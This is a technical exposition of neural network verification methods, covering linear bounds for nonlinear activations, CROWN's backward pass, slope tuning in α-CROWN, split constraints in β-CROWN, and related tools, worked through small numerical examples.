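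Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and tanh are S-shaped. Both are convex below zero and concave above it. Zhang and colleagues choose the lines according to where the interval lies:

| Interval | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | chord | tangent at any point of the interval |
| l ≥ 0 | tangent at any point of the interval | chord |
| l < 0 < u | tangent that passes through the left endpoint | tangent that passes through the right endpoint |

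In the last row, the upper line touches the curve at a point d ≥ 0 that satisfies

(σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l) = σ′(d).

This equation has no simple formula for d, so the program finds d by binary search. If d is at or beyond u, the upper line is the chord. The lower line is the mirror image.

A tangent at any point from d to u is also a sound upper line, so the verifier can choose the point of contact, much as it can choose α. On the concave side, the tangent is at or above the curve everywhere. Moving the point of contact to the right of d raises the tangent's value at l, so the line is also at or above the curve's left endpoint. Between l and 0 the curve is convex, so it is at or below its chord, and the chord is at or below the line because both of its ends are.

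For tanh on [−1, 2], the smallest valid d is about 0.458. The tangent at 0.3 fails because at z = −1 it is about −0.90, below tanh(−1) ≈ −0.76. The binary search narrows d to a short range. Returning the left end of that range gives a line slightly below the curve at l, while returning the right end is safe, apart from rounding.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, notes that an earlier method, DeepZ, needs no tangent search. DeepZ uses two parallel lines, one through each endpoint of the curve, whose slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. The curve is at least this steep throughout the interval, so it never falls below the line through its left endpoint or rises above the line through its right endpoint. According to the survey, CROWN's lines are more precise when the interval includes zero.

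### Products and max pooling

Some networks multiply two computed values. Examples are LSTMs, which process sequences step by step, and transformers, the architecture behind most language models. For a product xy the bounds are planes instead of lines. Suppose x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d]. Then x − a and y − c are both non-negative, and so is their product. Multiplying out (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0 gives

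xy ≥ cx + ay − ac.

Expanding (b − x)(d − y) ≥ 0 gives a second lower bound, xy ≥ dx + by − bd. Expanding (x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0 and (b − x)(y − c) ≥ 0 gives the upper bounds xy ≤ dx + ay − ad and xy ≤ cx + by − bc.

In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) take a weighted average of the two lower bounds and another of the two upper bounds. The bounds stay sound for any nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so the verifier can tune the weights in the same way as α.

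Max pooling outputs the largest of several inputs c₁, …, cₖ. Ehlers bounds its output y below by every input, y ≥ cᵢ, and above by

y ≤ Σ cᵢ − Σ lᵢ + max lᵢ,

where lᵢ is the lower limit of cᵢ. To see why this holds, suppose input m is the largest, so that y = cₘ. The sum of the other inputs is at least the sum of their lower limits, which is Σ lᵢ − lₘ, and this is at least Σ lᵢ − max lᵢ. Rearranging gives the bound.

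Ehlers describes these as the tightest possible linear constraints, which is true only if the verifier has no upper limits for the inputs. For two inputs between 0 and 1, the formula gives y ≤ c₁ + c₂, which allows y = 2 when both inputs are 1. Adding the constraint that y is at most the largest upper limit, here 1, excludes that value.

### Splitting functions that stay curved

Unlike a ReLU split at zero, a split sigmoid is still curved in both halves. The verifier needs new lines for each half, and it may have to split the same neuron again, so the number of unstable neurons no longer limits the search depth.

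Shi and colleagues developed GenBaB, a part of α,β-CROWN that splits such functions. It divides a pre-activation interval [l, u] at a chosen point p into [l, p] and [p, u], which together cover the whole interval. The new lines for each piece must bound the function at every point of that piece. The parent's lines remain valid on both pieces because they hold on the whole interval, but lines made for one piece usually fail on the other. For example, if GenBaB splits tanh on [−1, 2] at zero, the lower line for [0, 2] is the chord, about 0.48z. At z = −1 this line equals about −0.48, which is above tanh(−1) ≈ −0.76, so using it for the left piece could produce a false proof.

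One value can also feed several functions. In an LSTM, for example, a stored value goes into both a tanh and a multiplication. After a split on that value, the bounds for both functions must hold on the smaller interval.

The position of p affects only how tight the bounds are. GenBaB scores each candidate by the area between the upper and lower lines, summed over the two pieces, and picks the point with the smallest total. For the sine function on [−2, 3], the best point is about 1.52, whereas the midpoint is 0.5.

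GenBaB computes the best points before the search and stores them in a table. For functions of one variable, the table covers interval endpoints from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.01. During the search, GenBaB looks up the closest interval and tries the midpoint if the table has no usable point. An approximate match is safe because only the point p comes from the table, and GenBaB computes the lines from the actual interval. Building the table took between 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 761 seconds for an LSTM, and GenBaB reuses the table for all queries on a model.

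Shi and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 CIFAR-10 queries that plain CROWN had failed to prove and for which an attack had found no counterexample. The table shows how many queries each version proved on two networks, each with four layers of 100 neurons. GeLU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

| Version | Sine network | GeLU network |
|---|---|---|
| No branching | 4 | 44 |
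| Splits at the midpoint, neuron choice adapted from a ReLU rule | 9 | 64 |
| Splits at the midpoint, new rule for choosing neurons | 56 | 74 |
| New rule and precomputed split points | 60 | 82 |

On the sine network, nearly all of the gain came from choosing better neurons. The split points made a larger difference on the GeLU network, but on most of the sigmoid and tanh networks they added at most one proof.

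In a separate comparison on a nine-layer sigmoid digit classifier, GenBaB proved 62 of 100 test images robust. The published figure for an earlier method built on the verifier Marabou was 96, but a gradient attack showed that at most 92 could be robust, so at least four of those 96 proofs must be wrong. Shi and colleagues don't identify the cause.

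## Carrying linear bounds through the whole network

The lines in the previous section bound each neuron in terms of its own input, but to prune a node, the verifier needs a bound on the margin in terms of the network's input x. In CROWN, Zhang and colleagues start from the margin and work backwards, replacing each activation with one of its two lines and substituting the layer before it. Shmuel and Katz note that DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, is another variant of back-substitution. The two methods are so similar that Wang and colleagues list their results in a single column.

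### The backward pass

Suppose the network has m layers and the last one outputs the margin. At every stage the verifier holds an inequality of the form

f(x) ≥ a·h⁽ᵏ⁾ + c for every x in the input region,

where h⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the outputs of layer k, a has one coefficient for each of them, and c is a constant. The algorithm is:

1. Start at k = m − 1, with the last layer's weights as a and its bias as c.
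2. For each neuron i in layer k, replace its output with its lower line if aᵢ ≥ 0 and with its upper line if aᵢ < 0. Multiply aᵢ by the slope of the chosen line, and add aᵢ times the line's intercept to c. The bound is now linear in the pre-activation values z⁽ᵏ⁾.
3. Substitute z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ and collect terms, which gives a bound in terms of h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾.
4. Reduce k by one. If k is now 0, then h⁽⁰⁾ = x and the bound is linear in the input. Otherwise return to step 2.

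Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, work through a small network by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ from −2 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 3, two hidden layers and no biases:

p₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, p₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂

q₁ = 4·ReLU(p₁) − 2·ReLU(p₂), q₂ = 2·ReLU(p₁) + ReLU(p₂)

f = −2·ReLU(q₁) + ReLU(q₂).

The intervals are [−5, 7] for p₁, [−10, 18] for p₂ and [−36, 28] for q₁. Since q₂ is never negative, ReLU(q₂) = q₂. All the unstable neurons use 0 as their lower line.

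The coefficient of ReLU(q₁) is −2, so the upper line 0.4375q₁ + 15.75 replaces it, giving f ≥ −0.875q₁ + q₂ − 31.5. Substituting the definitions of q₁ and q₂ turns this into

f ≥ −1.5·ReLU(p₁) + 2.75·ReLU(p₂) − 31.5.

Now ReLU(p₁) has a negative coefficient and takes its upper line, 7(p₁ + 5)/12, while ReLU(p₂) has a positive one and takes its lower line, 0. The result is f ≥ −0.875p₁ − 35.875, or in terms of the inputs

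f ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, where it equals −42. The true minimum is −33, at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1.5.

Interval arithmetic, a simpler method, gives only −56 because it combines the largest possible value of ReLU(q₁), 28, with the smallest possible value of q₂, 0. No input produces both, because q₁ = 28 requires ReLU(p₁) = 7, and then q₂ is at least 14. The backward pass preserves this connection. ReLU(p₁) reaches the output along two paths, and their coefficients, −3.5 and +2, partly cancel before the verifier chooses a line.

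For the same reason, it helps to start from the margin rather than from a classifier's separate scores. Zhang and colleagues first describe subtracting an upper bound on the wrong label's score from a lower bound on the correct label's score. They then note that the bound improves if the program first subtracts the wrong label's row of last-layer weights from the correct label's row, then bounds the difference in scores directly.

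### The minimum over the input region

The last step is to minimise a·x + c over the region. For a box, the minimum lies at a corner that depends on the signs of the coefficients. If the box contains every point whose coordinates all lie within ε of those of x₀, this gives

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … ).

Some queries limit the total size of the change instead of the change in each coordinate. They measure a change d by its p-norm, ‖d‖ₚ = (Σ|dᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), for some p ≥ 1. With p = 2 this is ordinary distance, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the largest |dᵢ|, which brings back the box. Hölder's inequality states that

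|a·d| ≤ ‖a‖ₛ ‖d‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/s = 1.

Setting d = x − x₀ and ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε shows that a·x + c is never below

a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖ₛ.

Some d of size ε always achieves equality, so this is the exact minimum of the linear function. All the looseness in the final bound therefore comes from the lines.

In the small network, x₀ = (0, 1) and ε = 2. The box formula gives −42 again. If the region is instead the disc of radius 2 around x₀, then p = s = 2 and the bound is about −40.66. For p = 1, s is infinite, ‖a‖ₛ is the largest |aᵢ|, and the bound is −40.25. The same lines remain valid for both regions because both lie inside the box.

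The input region can be any set over which the verifier can minimise a linear function, not only a norm ball. Xu, Shi and colleagues consider an attacker who may replace up to δ words of a sentence with synonyms. Each word contributes separately to the linear bound, so their dynamic program can go through the sentence word by word, storing the lowest total for each number of replacements so far. At each word, it compares keeping the word with using the synonym that has the lowest contribution.

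### Soundness, layer by layer

Induction from the last layer to the first shows that the backward pass is sound. The inductive claim is that f(x) ≥ a·h⁽ᵏ⁾ + c for every x in the region at every stage.

The claim holds with equality at the start because the last layer is linear. Suppose it holds at layer k, and consider one neuron with output hᵢ. If aᵢ ≥ 0, then aᵢhᵢ is at least aᵢ times the neuron's lower line, because hᵢ is at least that line. If aᵢ < 0, then aᵢhᵢ is at least aᵢ times the upper line, because hᵢ is at most that line and multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. Adding these inequalities over all neurons proves that step 2 preserves the claim. Step 3 replaces z⁽ᵏ⁾ with an expression equal to it, so the claim also holds at layer k − 1. At k = 0 the claim is f(x) ≥ a·x + c, so the minimum of a·x + c over the region is a sound lower bound on f.

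Zhang and colleagues write the same argument as a chain of functions that starts at f and ends at the linear function of x. Each function is at most the one before it, because relaxing an activation layer never raises the value.

The sign rule in step 2 is essential. Take the two-neuron margin with weight 3 again:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, for x from −1 to 1.

Suppose a program uses lower lines everywhere and sets both to 0. It then computes 0 − 3·0 + 0.1 = 0.1 and reports "verified", although g(1) = −0.4. Each line is correct for its neuron, and the intervals are correct too, but the program subtracts too little because the lower line underestimates the term being subtracted.

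In deeper networks, the choice between a ReLU's lower and upper lines must follow the sign of its accumulated coefficient, which can differ from the signs of the individual weights. In the network of Xu, Shi and colleagues, both weights leaving ReLU(p₁) are positive, 4 and 2, but its accumulated coefficient is −1.5. A program that used only the signs of the weights would choose the lower line and obtain a lower bound of −31.5, which is unsound because the true minimum is −33.

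Such mistakes don't affect stable neurons, whose two lines coincide. A test on a very small input region, where most neurons are stable, could therefore miss these mistakes.

### Intervals for the hidden layers

The proof assumes that every pre-activation interval is correct. The verifier has to compute these intervals itself, and it does so in order from the first layer to the last.

Interval arithmetic is the way to bound each neuron that takes the least computation. To find the lower limit of z = w·h + b, the program multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then adds the bias. Swapping the limits gives the upper limit of z. The pass computes two numbers per neuron, so it takes about twice as much computation as running the network. The limits are exact in the first layer when the input region is a box, but they can be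 very loose in later layers because the method treats neurons as independent even when they share inputs.

Alternatively, the verifier can run the backward pass once for each hidden neuron, treating that neuron as the output. Bounding z from below gives l, and bounding −z from below gives −u. Each run needs only the intervals of earlier layers, which the verifier has already computed. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give the total running time as order m²n³, compared with mn³ for the final outputs alone. Their implementation took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

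Verifiers can also mix the methods, for instance by using interval arithmetic for the hidden layers and the backward pass for the output. Xu, Shi and colleagues describe a third option, forward mode, which carries a pair of linear functions of x from each layer to the next. It takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. On their small network its lower bound is −56, no better than interval arithmetic, because it fixes the lines for q₁ and q₂ separately, before f combines them, so the contributions from the two paths can no longer cancel.

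The tightness of these intervals matters a great deal. For several small digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues used 80% of the time budget to compute some of the hidden intervals with a mixed-integer solver before they started branching.

A second induction shows that the intervals are sound. The first layer's intervals follow directly from the input region. If all intervals up to layer k − 1 are correct, the lines for those layers are valid, so the intervals computed for layer k are also correct. An error at any point leaves everything after it unjustified.

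Suppose a bug in the small network's verifier sets the upper limit of p₁ to 5 instead of 7. Interval arithmetic, with no further mistakes, then gives [−36, 20] for q₁, which is also wrong because q₁ = 22 at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1.5. The backward pass builds its lines from both wrong intervals and returns about −30.86, which is above the true minimum of −33. A programmer who noticed the bad interval for q₁ and checked only the second layer's code would find nothing wrong.

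Intervals computed for one region can also be invalid for a larger one. To find the largest ε at which an image is provably robust, Zhang and colleagues try a value, then raise or lower it. They recompute all the intervals at each trial because the lines depend on ε. A program that reused the intervals from a smaller ε could report an unsound bound.

### The two-neuron example at the root

In the original example,

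f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, for x from −1 to 1,

the first neuron has coefficient 1 and takes its lower line αx. The second has coefficient −1 and takes its upper line 0.25(x + 1). This gives

f(x) ≥ αx − 0.25(x + 1) + 0.1 = (α − 0.25)x − 0.15.

The minimum over the region is −0.15 − |α − 0.25|.

| Slope α | Linear bound | Its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25x − 0.15 | −0.4, at x = 1 |
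| 1 | 0.75x − 0.15 | −0.9, at x = −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15, everywhere |

All three lower bounds are sound, since the true minimum is 0.1. None is positive, and no other slope gives a better bound than 0.25 does, so the verifier can't prune the root. The remaining gap comes from the second neuron, whose upper line equals 0.25 at x = 0, where the neuron outputs 0.

CROWN's rule for choosing slopes picks α = 1 here, which gives a bound of −0.9, worse than the −0.4 from interval arithmetic. The rule is based only on the area between the line and the ReLU, not on how the rest of the margin depends on that neuron. Xu, Shi and colleagues point out that with α = 0 the relaxation is provably tighter than interval arithmetic.

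The share of images that a single pass can prove robust also varies widely between networks. Wang and colleagues ran CROWN on 1,000 images for each of several classifiers. On a CIFAR-10 network with skip connections, it proved 24.1% of the images robust, and attacks showed that at most 24.8% could be. On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, it proved only 16.0% robust, while the upper limit from attacks was 84.2%.

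### α-CROWN: tuning the slopes

Since the best slope depends on the query, a verifier can search for it. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu and colleagues treat the slopes of all unstable neurons as variables and improve them with gradients, a method now known as α-CROWN. In each round, the program runs the backward pass with the current slopes, computes how the resulting bound would change with each slope, and moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound. It then clips each slope to [0, 1].

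In the two-neuron example, the bound rises with the slope α below 0.25 and falls above it. Starting from CROWN's choice of α = 1 and lowering it by 0.3 at each step gives slopes of 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, with bounds of −0.9, −0.6, −0.3 and −0.3. The last step overshoots the best slope, but every bound is sound, so the program can stop after any step and keep the best bound found so far. Wang and colleagues note that this remains true when the search is not convex and may settle on slopes far from the best.

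For the same reason, a slip in the formula published in *Fast and Complete* would not affect soundness. The formula takes the minimum over α for the lower bound, where the method needs the maximum, so a program that followed it literally would look for the loosest sound bound instead of the tightest. Wang and colleagues print the formula with the maximum.

Soundness depends on only one part of the optimiser, the step that keeps slopes between 0 and 1. Raising the weight of the second neuron to 6 makes the margin ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1 and the linear bound (α − 1.5)x − 1.4. Without the limit on slopes, gradient ascent would move α towards 1.5 and report −1.4, which is above the true minimum of −1.9 at x = 1. With the limit, α stops at 1 and the bound is exactly −1.9.

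If the pre-activation intervals stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program with the triangle relaxation. Xu and colleagues credit this result to Salman and others. Wang and colleagues extend it to nodes with splits, which the next section covers. In the two-neuron example, both methods give −0.15.

Tuned slopes can even do better than that linear program, because they also affect the hidden intervals. When the verifier computes those intervals by backward passes, each pass has slopes of its own, and better slopes there make the intervals narrower and the lines tighter. A linear programming solver can't adjust the intervals in this way, since the problem would no longer be linear. Applied to the small network with two hidden layers, the different choices give these bounds:

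| Method | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −56 |
| Backward pass, slopes from CROWN's rule | −66 |
| Backward pass, all slopes 0 | −42 |
| Backward pass, best slopes, intervals unchanged | −40.69 |
| Best slopes, including those for the interval of q₁ | −36.75 |
| True minimum | −33 |

For the fifth row, a slope of about 0.29 for ReLU(p₂) lowers the upper limit of q₁ from 28 to 24.5. The final pass uses a slope of about 0.07 for the same neuron. The two slopes can differ because each pass is a separate proof and can use any valid line.

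Giving every hidden neuron its own set of slopes takes a lot of memory, because the number of variables grows as L²d² in a network with L layers of d neurons. Wang and colleagues therefore share one set among all the neurons of a layer, which reduces the number to order L²d. Sharing loosens the bounds somewhat but keeps every slope within its permitted range. Xu and colleagues estimate that tuning the slopes on a graphics processor is ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program.

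### General computation graphs

The algorithm so far assumes that each layer feeds only the next one. Many networks have a different structure. In a residual network, for example, a layer's output also skips ahead and joins the result of a later layer. Programmers used to derive the bounds by hand for each new architecture. Xu, Shi and colleagues automated this in a library called auto_LiRPA, which takes an ordinary network written in PyTorch, a common machine learning framework, and derives the bounds from its structure. (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, a general name for this family of methods.)

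The library represents the network as a graph in which each vertex is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and arrows lead from an operation's inputs to its result. At every stage it holds a lower bound on the output of the form

f ≥ Σ Aᵢhᵢ + d,

where the sum may include any operation in the graph. At first the only term is the output itself, with coefficient 1. To remove a term Aᵢhᵢ, the library calls a rule for that type of operation. The rule must return coefficients Λⱼ for the operation's inputs and a constant Δ such that

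Σ Λⱼhⱼ + Δ ≤ Aᵢhᵢ

throughout the region. The library adds each Λⱼ to the coefficient that input j already has, adds Δ to d, and sets Aᵢ to zero. When only the network's inputs are left, the bound is complete.

If a value feeds two later operations, the library must process both before it processes that value. For each operation, it counts the unprocessed operations that use its output, and it processes the operation only when that count reaches zero. Contributions from different paths can then cancel before the library applies the rule, which depends on the sign of their total. If the library processed the value too soon, the final bound would omit the second path's contribution. The soundness proof of Xu, Shi and colleagues therefore begins by showing that the algorithm visits each operation exactly once, after everything that uses it. The rest is the same induction as before, with operations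 in place of layers.

Most operations need one of three kinds of rule. Dense and convolutional layers are linear, so their rule is an exact substitution. Activations use two lines and the sign rule. Products and quotients of two computed values use planes, and a product of two computed matrices consists of sums of such products. The theorem for the whole graph assumes that these rules are correct, so one wrong rule makes every bound that passes through it unreliable. A later section describes such an error in auto_LiRPA's rule for pooling.

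The tighter method made a large difference for one transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences, which had an accuracy of 82.0% after ordinary training. When an attacker could replace up to six words with synonyms, interval arithmetic verified correct answers on only 0.6% of the test sentences. Forward mode verified 35.0%, and combining forward mode for the hidden intervals with a backward pass for the output verified 38.7%. For an LSTM trained the same way, none of the three methods verified more than 0.6%.

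Researchers can also add new operations, provided they prove a rule for each. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies neural networks that control physical systems. At each time step, the network takes the system's state as input and outputs an action, and the equations of motion then determine the next state. The paper joins many such steps into one graph, so a single backward pass can follow a value through both the network and the equations of motion. These equations may involve several variables at once, which the standard rules don't cover directly.

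The rule starts from known lower and upper values of the function at the points of a grid. Joining the lower values by flat pieces gives a surface that never rises above the function. To get a single linear lower bound, the program picks any slopes a and sets the constant to the smallest value of L(p) − a·p over all grid points p, where L(p) is the lower value at p. The resulting plane lies on or below the surface at every grid point, and therefore everywhere, because the surface is flat between grid points. The upper bound works the same way, using the upper values and the largest difference. The program can tune the slopes by gradient ascent like those of a ReLU, but they need no limits because the constant adjusts to whatever slopes it picks.

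## Bounds at a node where some neurons are fixed

The bounds in the previous section hold for the whole input region. In the two-neuron example the best of them is −0.15, which isn't enough to prune the root, so the verifier has to split a neuron and bound each child. It can run the same backward pass on a child, but that pass doesn't use the split constraint. Wang and colleagues developed β-CROWN to include the constraint in the pass.

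### What a split changes

Suppose the search splits neuron j and moves to the child with zⱼ ≥ 0. This has three effects:

- On this node ReLU(zⱼ) = zⱼ, so both of the neuron's lines become zⱼ and its relaxation is exact. (In the other child both lines are 0.)
- Inputs with zⱼ < 0 no longer belong to the node, so the bound doesn't have to hold there.
- The intervals of other neurons may shrink, because fewer inputs remain. Some unstable neurons may become stable.

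In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) note that a split in one layer can affect the intervals in every later layer. A split can also affect other neurons in the same layer. In the example, both neurons are in the first layer. The split x ≥ 0 shrinks the interval of z2 from [−1.5, 0.5] to [−0.5, 0.5], and the split x ≤ 0 turns the second neuron off.

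A split on one neuron does not always shrink another neuron's interval. If two inputs x and y lie between −1 and 1, the split x − y ≥ 0 leaves the interval of a neuron with input x + y at [−2, 2], because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy the split. Wang and colleagues use this case to show what ordinary bound propagation misses, but a neuron with input 2y − x would be a better example, since the split lowers its upper limit from 3 to 1.

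A verifier can ignore some or all of these effects and still get a sound bound. Every input in the child also belongs to the parent, so the parent's lines and intervals remain valid. The verifier can, for example, replace ReLU(zⱼ) with zⱼ but still minimise over the whole region, including inputs that violate the split. The linear function may exceed f at those inputs, but including them can only lower the minimum.

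### One multiplier per split

Take the child x ≥ 0 and keep the root's upper line for the second neuron, 0.25(x + 1). The first neuron now outputs exactly x, so the linear bound is the one that the root gets with slope 1:

f(x) ≥ 0.75x − 0.15.

Its minimum over the whole region is −0.9, worse than the −0.15 obtained at the root with slope 0.25. But that minimum is at x = −1, which the split excludes.

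To use the split, choose a number β ≥ 0. On this node βx is never negative, so subtracting it keeps the inequality true:

f(x) ≥ (0.75 − β)x − 0.15.

The minimum over the region is now −0.15 − |0.75 − β|, and β = 0.75 brings the bound back to −0.15.

The general method treats every split in this way. Write each split constraint as sⱼzⱼ ≤ 0, where sⱼ is −1 for the split zⱼ ≥ 0 and +1 for the split zⱼ ≤ 0. Give each split a multiplier βⱼ, and add the weighted constraints to the margin. The result is the Lagrangian:

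L(x, β) = f(x) + Σ βⱼ sⱼ zⱼ(x).

For any non-negative multipliers, the minimum of L over the whole input region is a sound lower bound for the node. At any input x in the node, each term βⱼsⱼzⱼ(x) is zero or negative, so L(x, β) ≤ f(x). The minimum of L over the region is at most L(x, β), and therefore at most f(x). This property is called weak duality.

L still contains the network's activations, so the verifier needs a linear bound for it. β-CROWN gets one by adding a step to the backward pass. After the pass has replaced the activations of layer k with lines, the bound is linear in the pre-activation values z⁽ᵏ⁾. For each split neuron in that layer, β-CROWN adds βⱼsⱼ to the coefficient of zⱼ. It then substitutes the previous layer as usual, which carries the new term back through any earlier layers. The choice between lower and upper lines in those layers must therefore depend on coefficients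 that include the new term.

The soundness proof from the previous section needs only small changes. The inductive claim is now that f(x) ≥ a·h⁽ᵏ⁾ + c for every x in the node, rather than in the whole region. The new step preserves this claim because it adds a term that is never positive on the node. At the input layer, f(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in the node. Since the node is contained in the region, the minimum of a·x + c over the whole region is still a lower bound on f over the node. The only assumption about the multipliers is that they are nonnegative.

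Wang and colleagues state the result as

min f over the node ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over the region of (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c,

where P and q describe how the multipliers change the coefficients and the constant. For a box of radius ε around x₀, the inner minimum is

a·x₀ + c + (Pᵀx₀ + q)·β − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. In the example, x₀ = 0, ε = 1, a = 0.75, P = −1, q = 0 and c = −0.15, which gives −0.15 − |0.75 − β| again. The program improves β by gradient ascent, together with the slopes of the remaining unstable neurons, and resets any negative multiplier to zero. In the experiments it took 20 steps per node. With β = 0 the method reduces to CROWN with the split neurons fixed. Akinwande and colleagues still present this construction in 2026 as the sound way to handle neuron splits.

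A sign error in the new step would be serious. Take the version of the example with weight 3 on the second neuron, and the leaf where both neurons are on. The margin there is 1.6 − 2x, and its true minimum is −0.4, at x = 1. The split x − 0.5 ≥ 0 requires the program to subtract β(x − 0.5). If it adds this term instead, β = 2 gives

1.6 − 2x + 2(x − 0.5) = 0.6,

and the verifier prunes a leaf that contains counterexamples. Gradient ascent would make the error worse, since 0.6 is the largest value that the wrong formula can produce and the optimiser would move towards it.

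### The two children of the example

In the child x ≥ 0, the bound of −0.15 is still loose because the second neuron's upper line was made for the interval [−1.5, 0.5]. The verifier can use the split to tighten this interval too. For any β ≥ 0,

z2 = x − 0.5 ≥ x − 0.5 − βx,

and β = 1 gives a lower limit of −0.5. On the new interval [−0.5, 0.5], the upper line is 0.5(z2 + 0.5) = 0.5x. The margin then satisfies

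f(x) ≥ x − 0.5x + 0.1 = 0.5x + 0.1.

A multiplier of 0.5 on the split removes the term 0.5x and leaves 0.1, the true minimum on this node. The verifier prunes it.

The following bounds for this child are all sound:

| What the verifier uses | Bound |
|---|---|
| Root's bound, with its best slope | −0.15 |
| First neuron fixed, old interval for z2, β = 0 | −0.9 |
| First neuron fixed, old interval for z2, β = 0.75 | −0.15 |
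| First neuron fixed, new interval for z2, β = 0 | −0.4 |
| First neuron fixed, new interval for z2, β = 0.5 | 0.1 |

In the child x ≤ 0, z2 is at most −0.5, so both neurons are off and f(x) = 0.1. The verifier prunes this child as well, and the property holds for the whole region by the tree theorem.

If the verifier had kept the old interval for z2, the best bound would have been −0.15 in both children. It would then have had to split the second neuron in each, giving four leaves instead of two.

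### How often to recompute intervals

Bunel and colleagues tested a verifier that recomputes all the intervals after each split by solving linear programs that include the new constraint. This gives tighter relaxations but takes a lot of computation. De Palma and colleagues estimate that recomputing even just the later layers takes thousands of bound computations per node for a medium-sized convolutional network, so they compute the hidden intervals once, at the root. Wang and colleagues do the same in their experiments, then update only the split neuron's interval. Both groups found that the time saved let the search examine enough extra nodes to make up for the looser bounds.

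β-CROWN can tighten the hidden intervals in principle, by giving each hidden neuron's backward pass multipliers of its own. But the formula of Wang and colleagues for a hidden interval uses only splits in earlier layers. It would not shrink the interval of z2 in the example, because the split neuron is in the same layer. Using such a split is equally sound, as the calculation above shows.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates the intervals without repeating the backward passes. When the verifier first computes the intervals, it gets linear lower and upper bounds on each neuron's input as functions of x. The method stores these bounds and, at each node, minimises the lower bounds and maximises the upper bounds again over a smaller set of inputs.

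Finding the smaller set requires a linear constraint on x that follows from the split. For a first-layer neuron, the split is already linear in x. For a deeper neuron, the stored bounds on z are linear in x, and the split z ≤ 0 implies that the lower bound is at most zero, while z ≥ 0 implies that the upper bound is at least zero. Using the opposite bound in either case could exclude inputs that belong to the node.

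The faster of the paper's two procedures, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box around the inputs that satisfy the constraint. Suppose the constraint is a·x + c ≤ 0 and aᵢ is positive. If mⱼ is the smallest value of aⱼxⱼ on the box, then

xᵢ ≤ −(c + Σ mⱼ)/aᵢ, summing over all j other than i.

When aᵢ is negative, the same expression is a lower limit. In the example, the split x ≥ 0 shrinks the box to [0, 1], and evaluating z2 = x − 0.5 on this box gives [−0.5, 0.5] without another backward pass.

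A box can't represent every constraint, though. With x and y between −1 and 1, the split x − y ≥ 0 allows each input to take any value in its range, so the box doesn't shrink and the upper limit of 2y − x stays at 3. The other procedure, complete clipping, uses a multiplier for each neuron's limit instead:

2y − x ≤ 2y − x + β(x − y),

and β = 1 gives y, which is at most 1. With a single constraint, the bound is a concave function of β made of straight pieces, so the program can find the exact optimum by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

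For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, repeating the backward passes can take 10 seconds per node, compared with 0.3 seconds for evaluating the stored bounds on a smaller box. The method reduced the number of nodes by up to 96% on some benchmarks and is now part of α,β-CROWN.

Clipping can also use the condition f(x) ≤ 0, which every counterexample satisfies. The resulting intervals, like Ehlers's intervals in an earlier section, are valid only for possible counterexamples.

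### Linear programs and unfinished answers

A verifier can also bound a node by solving a linear program. Its variables are the inputs and the values of all the neurons. Its constraints are the input box, the linear layers, the triangle for each unstable neuron, the exact line for each fixed neuron, and the splits. The minimum of f under these constraints is a sound lower bound.

Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN gives the same bound as the linear program if it uses the same intervals and the best possible slopes and multipliers. Their proof uses the dual of the linear program, a second optimisation problem that maximises the lower bound obtained by combining the constraints with multipliers. If the linear program has a solution, the largest such bound equals the program's minimum. The βs are the multipliers of the split constraints. An unstable neuron's slope is α = γ/(μ + γ), where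 μ is the multiplier of the constraint that its output is at least 0, and γ is the multiplier of the constraint that its output is at least z.

In the child x ≥ 0, with the old interval for z2, the linear program minimises 0.75x − 0.15 over x from 0 to 1. The minimum is −0.15, the same bound that β-CROWN gives with β = 0.75.

β-CROWN can stop after any step and still have a sound bound. A solver for the original (primal) problem may move through points that satisfy the constraints, lowering the objective as it goes. If it stops early, its current value may be above the minimum, so the verifier can't use it as a lower bound.

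Stopping a primal solver early can give an invalid lower bound. On the leaf with weight 3, the linear program minimises 1.6 − 2x for x from 0.5 to 1. A primal solver that starts at x = 0.5 has an objective value of 0.6 there. If the verifier stopped the solver at that point and treated 0.6 as a lower bound, it would prune a leaf whose true minimum is −0.4. β-CROWN with β = 0 gives −0.4 on this leaf, and larger values of β give lower results.

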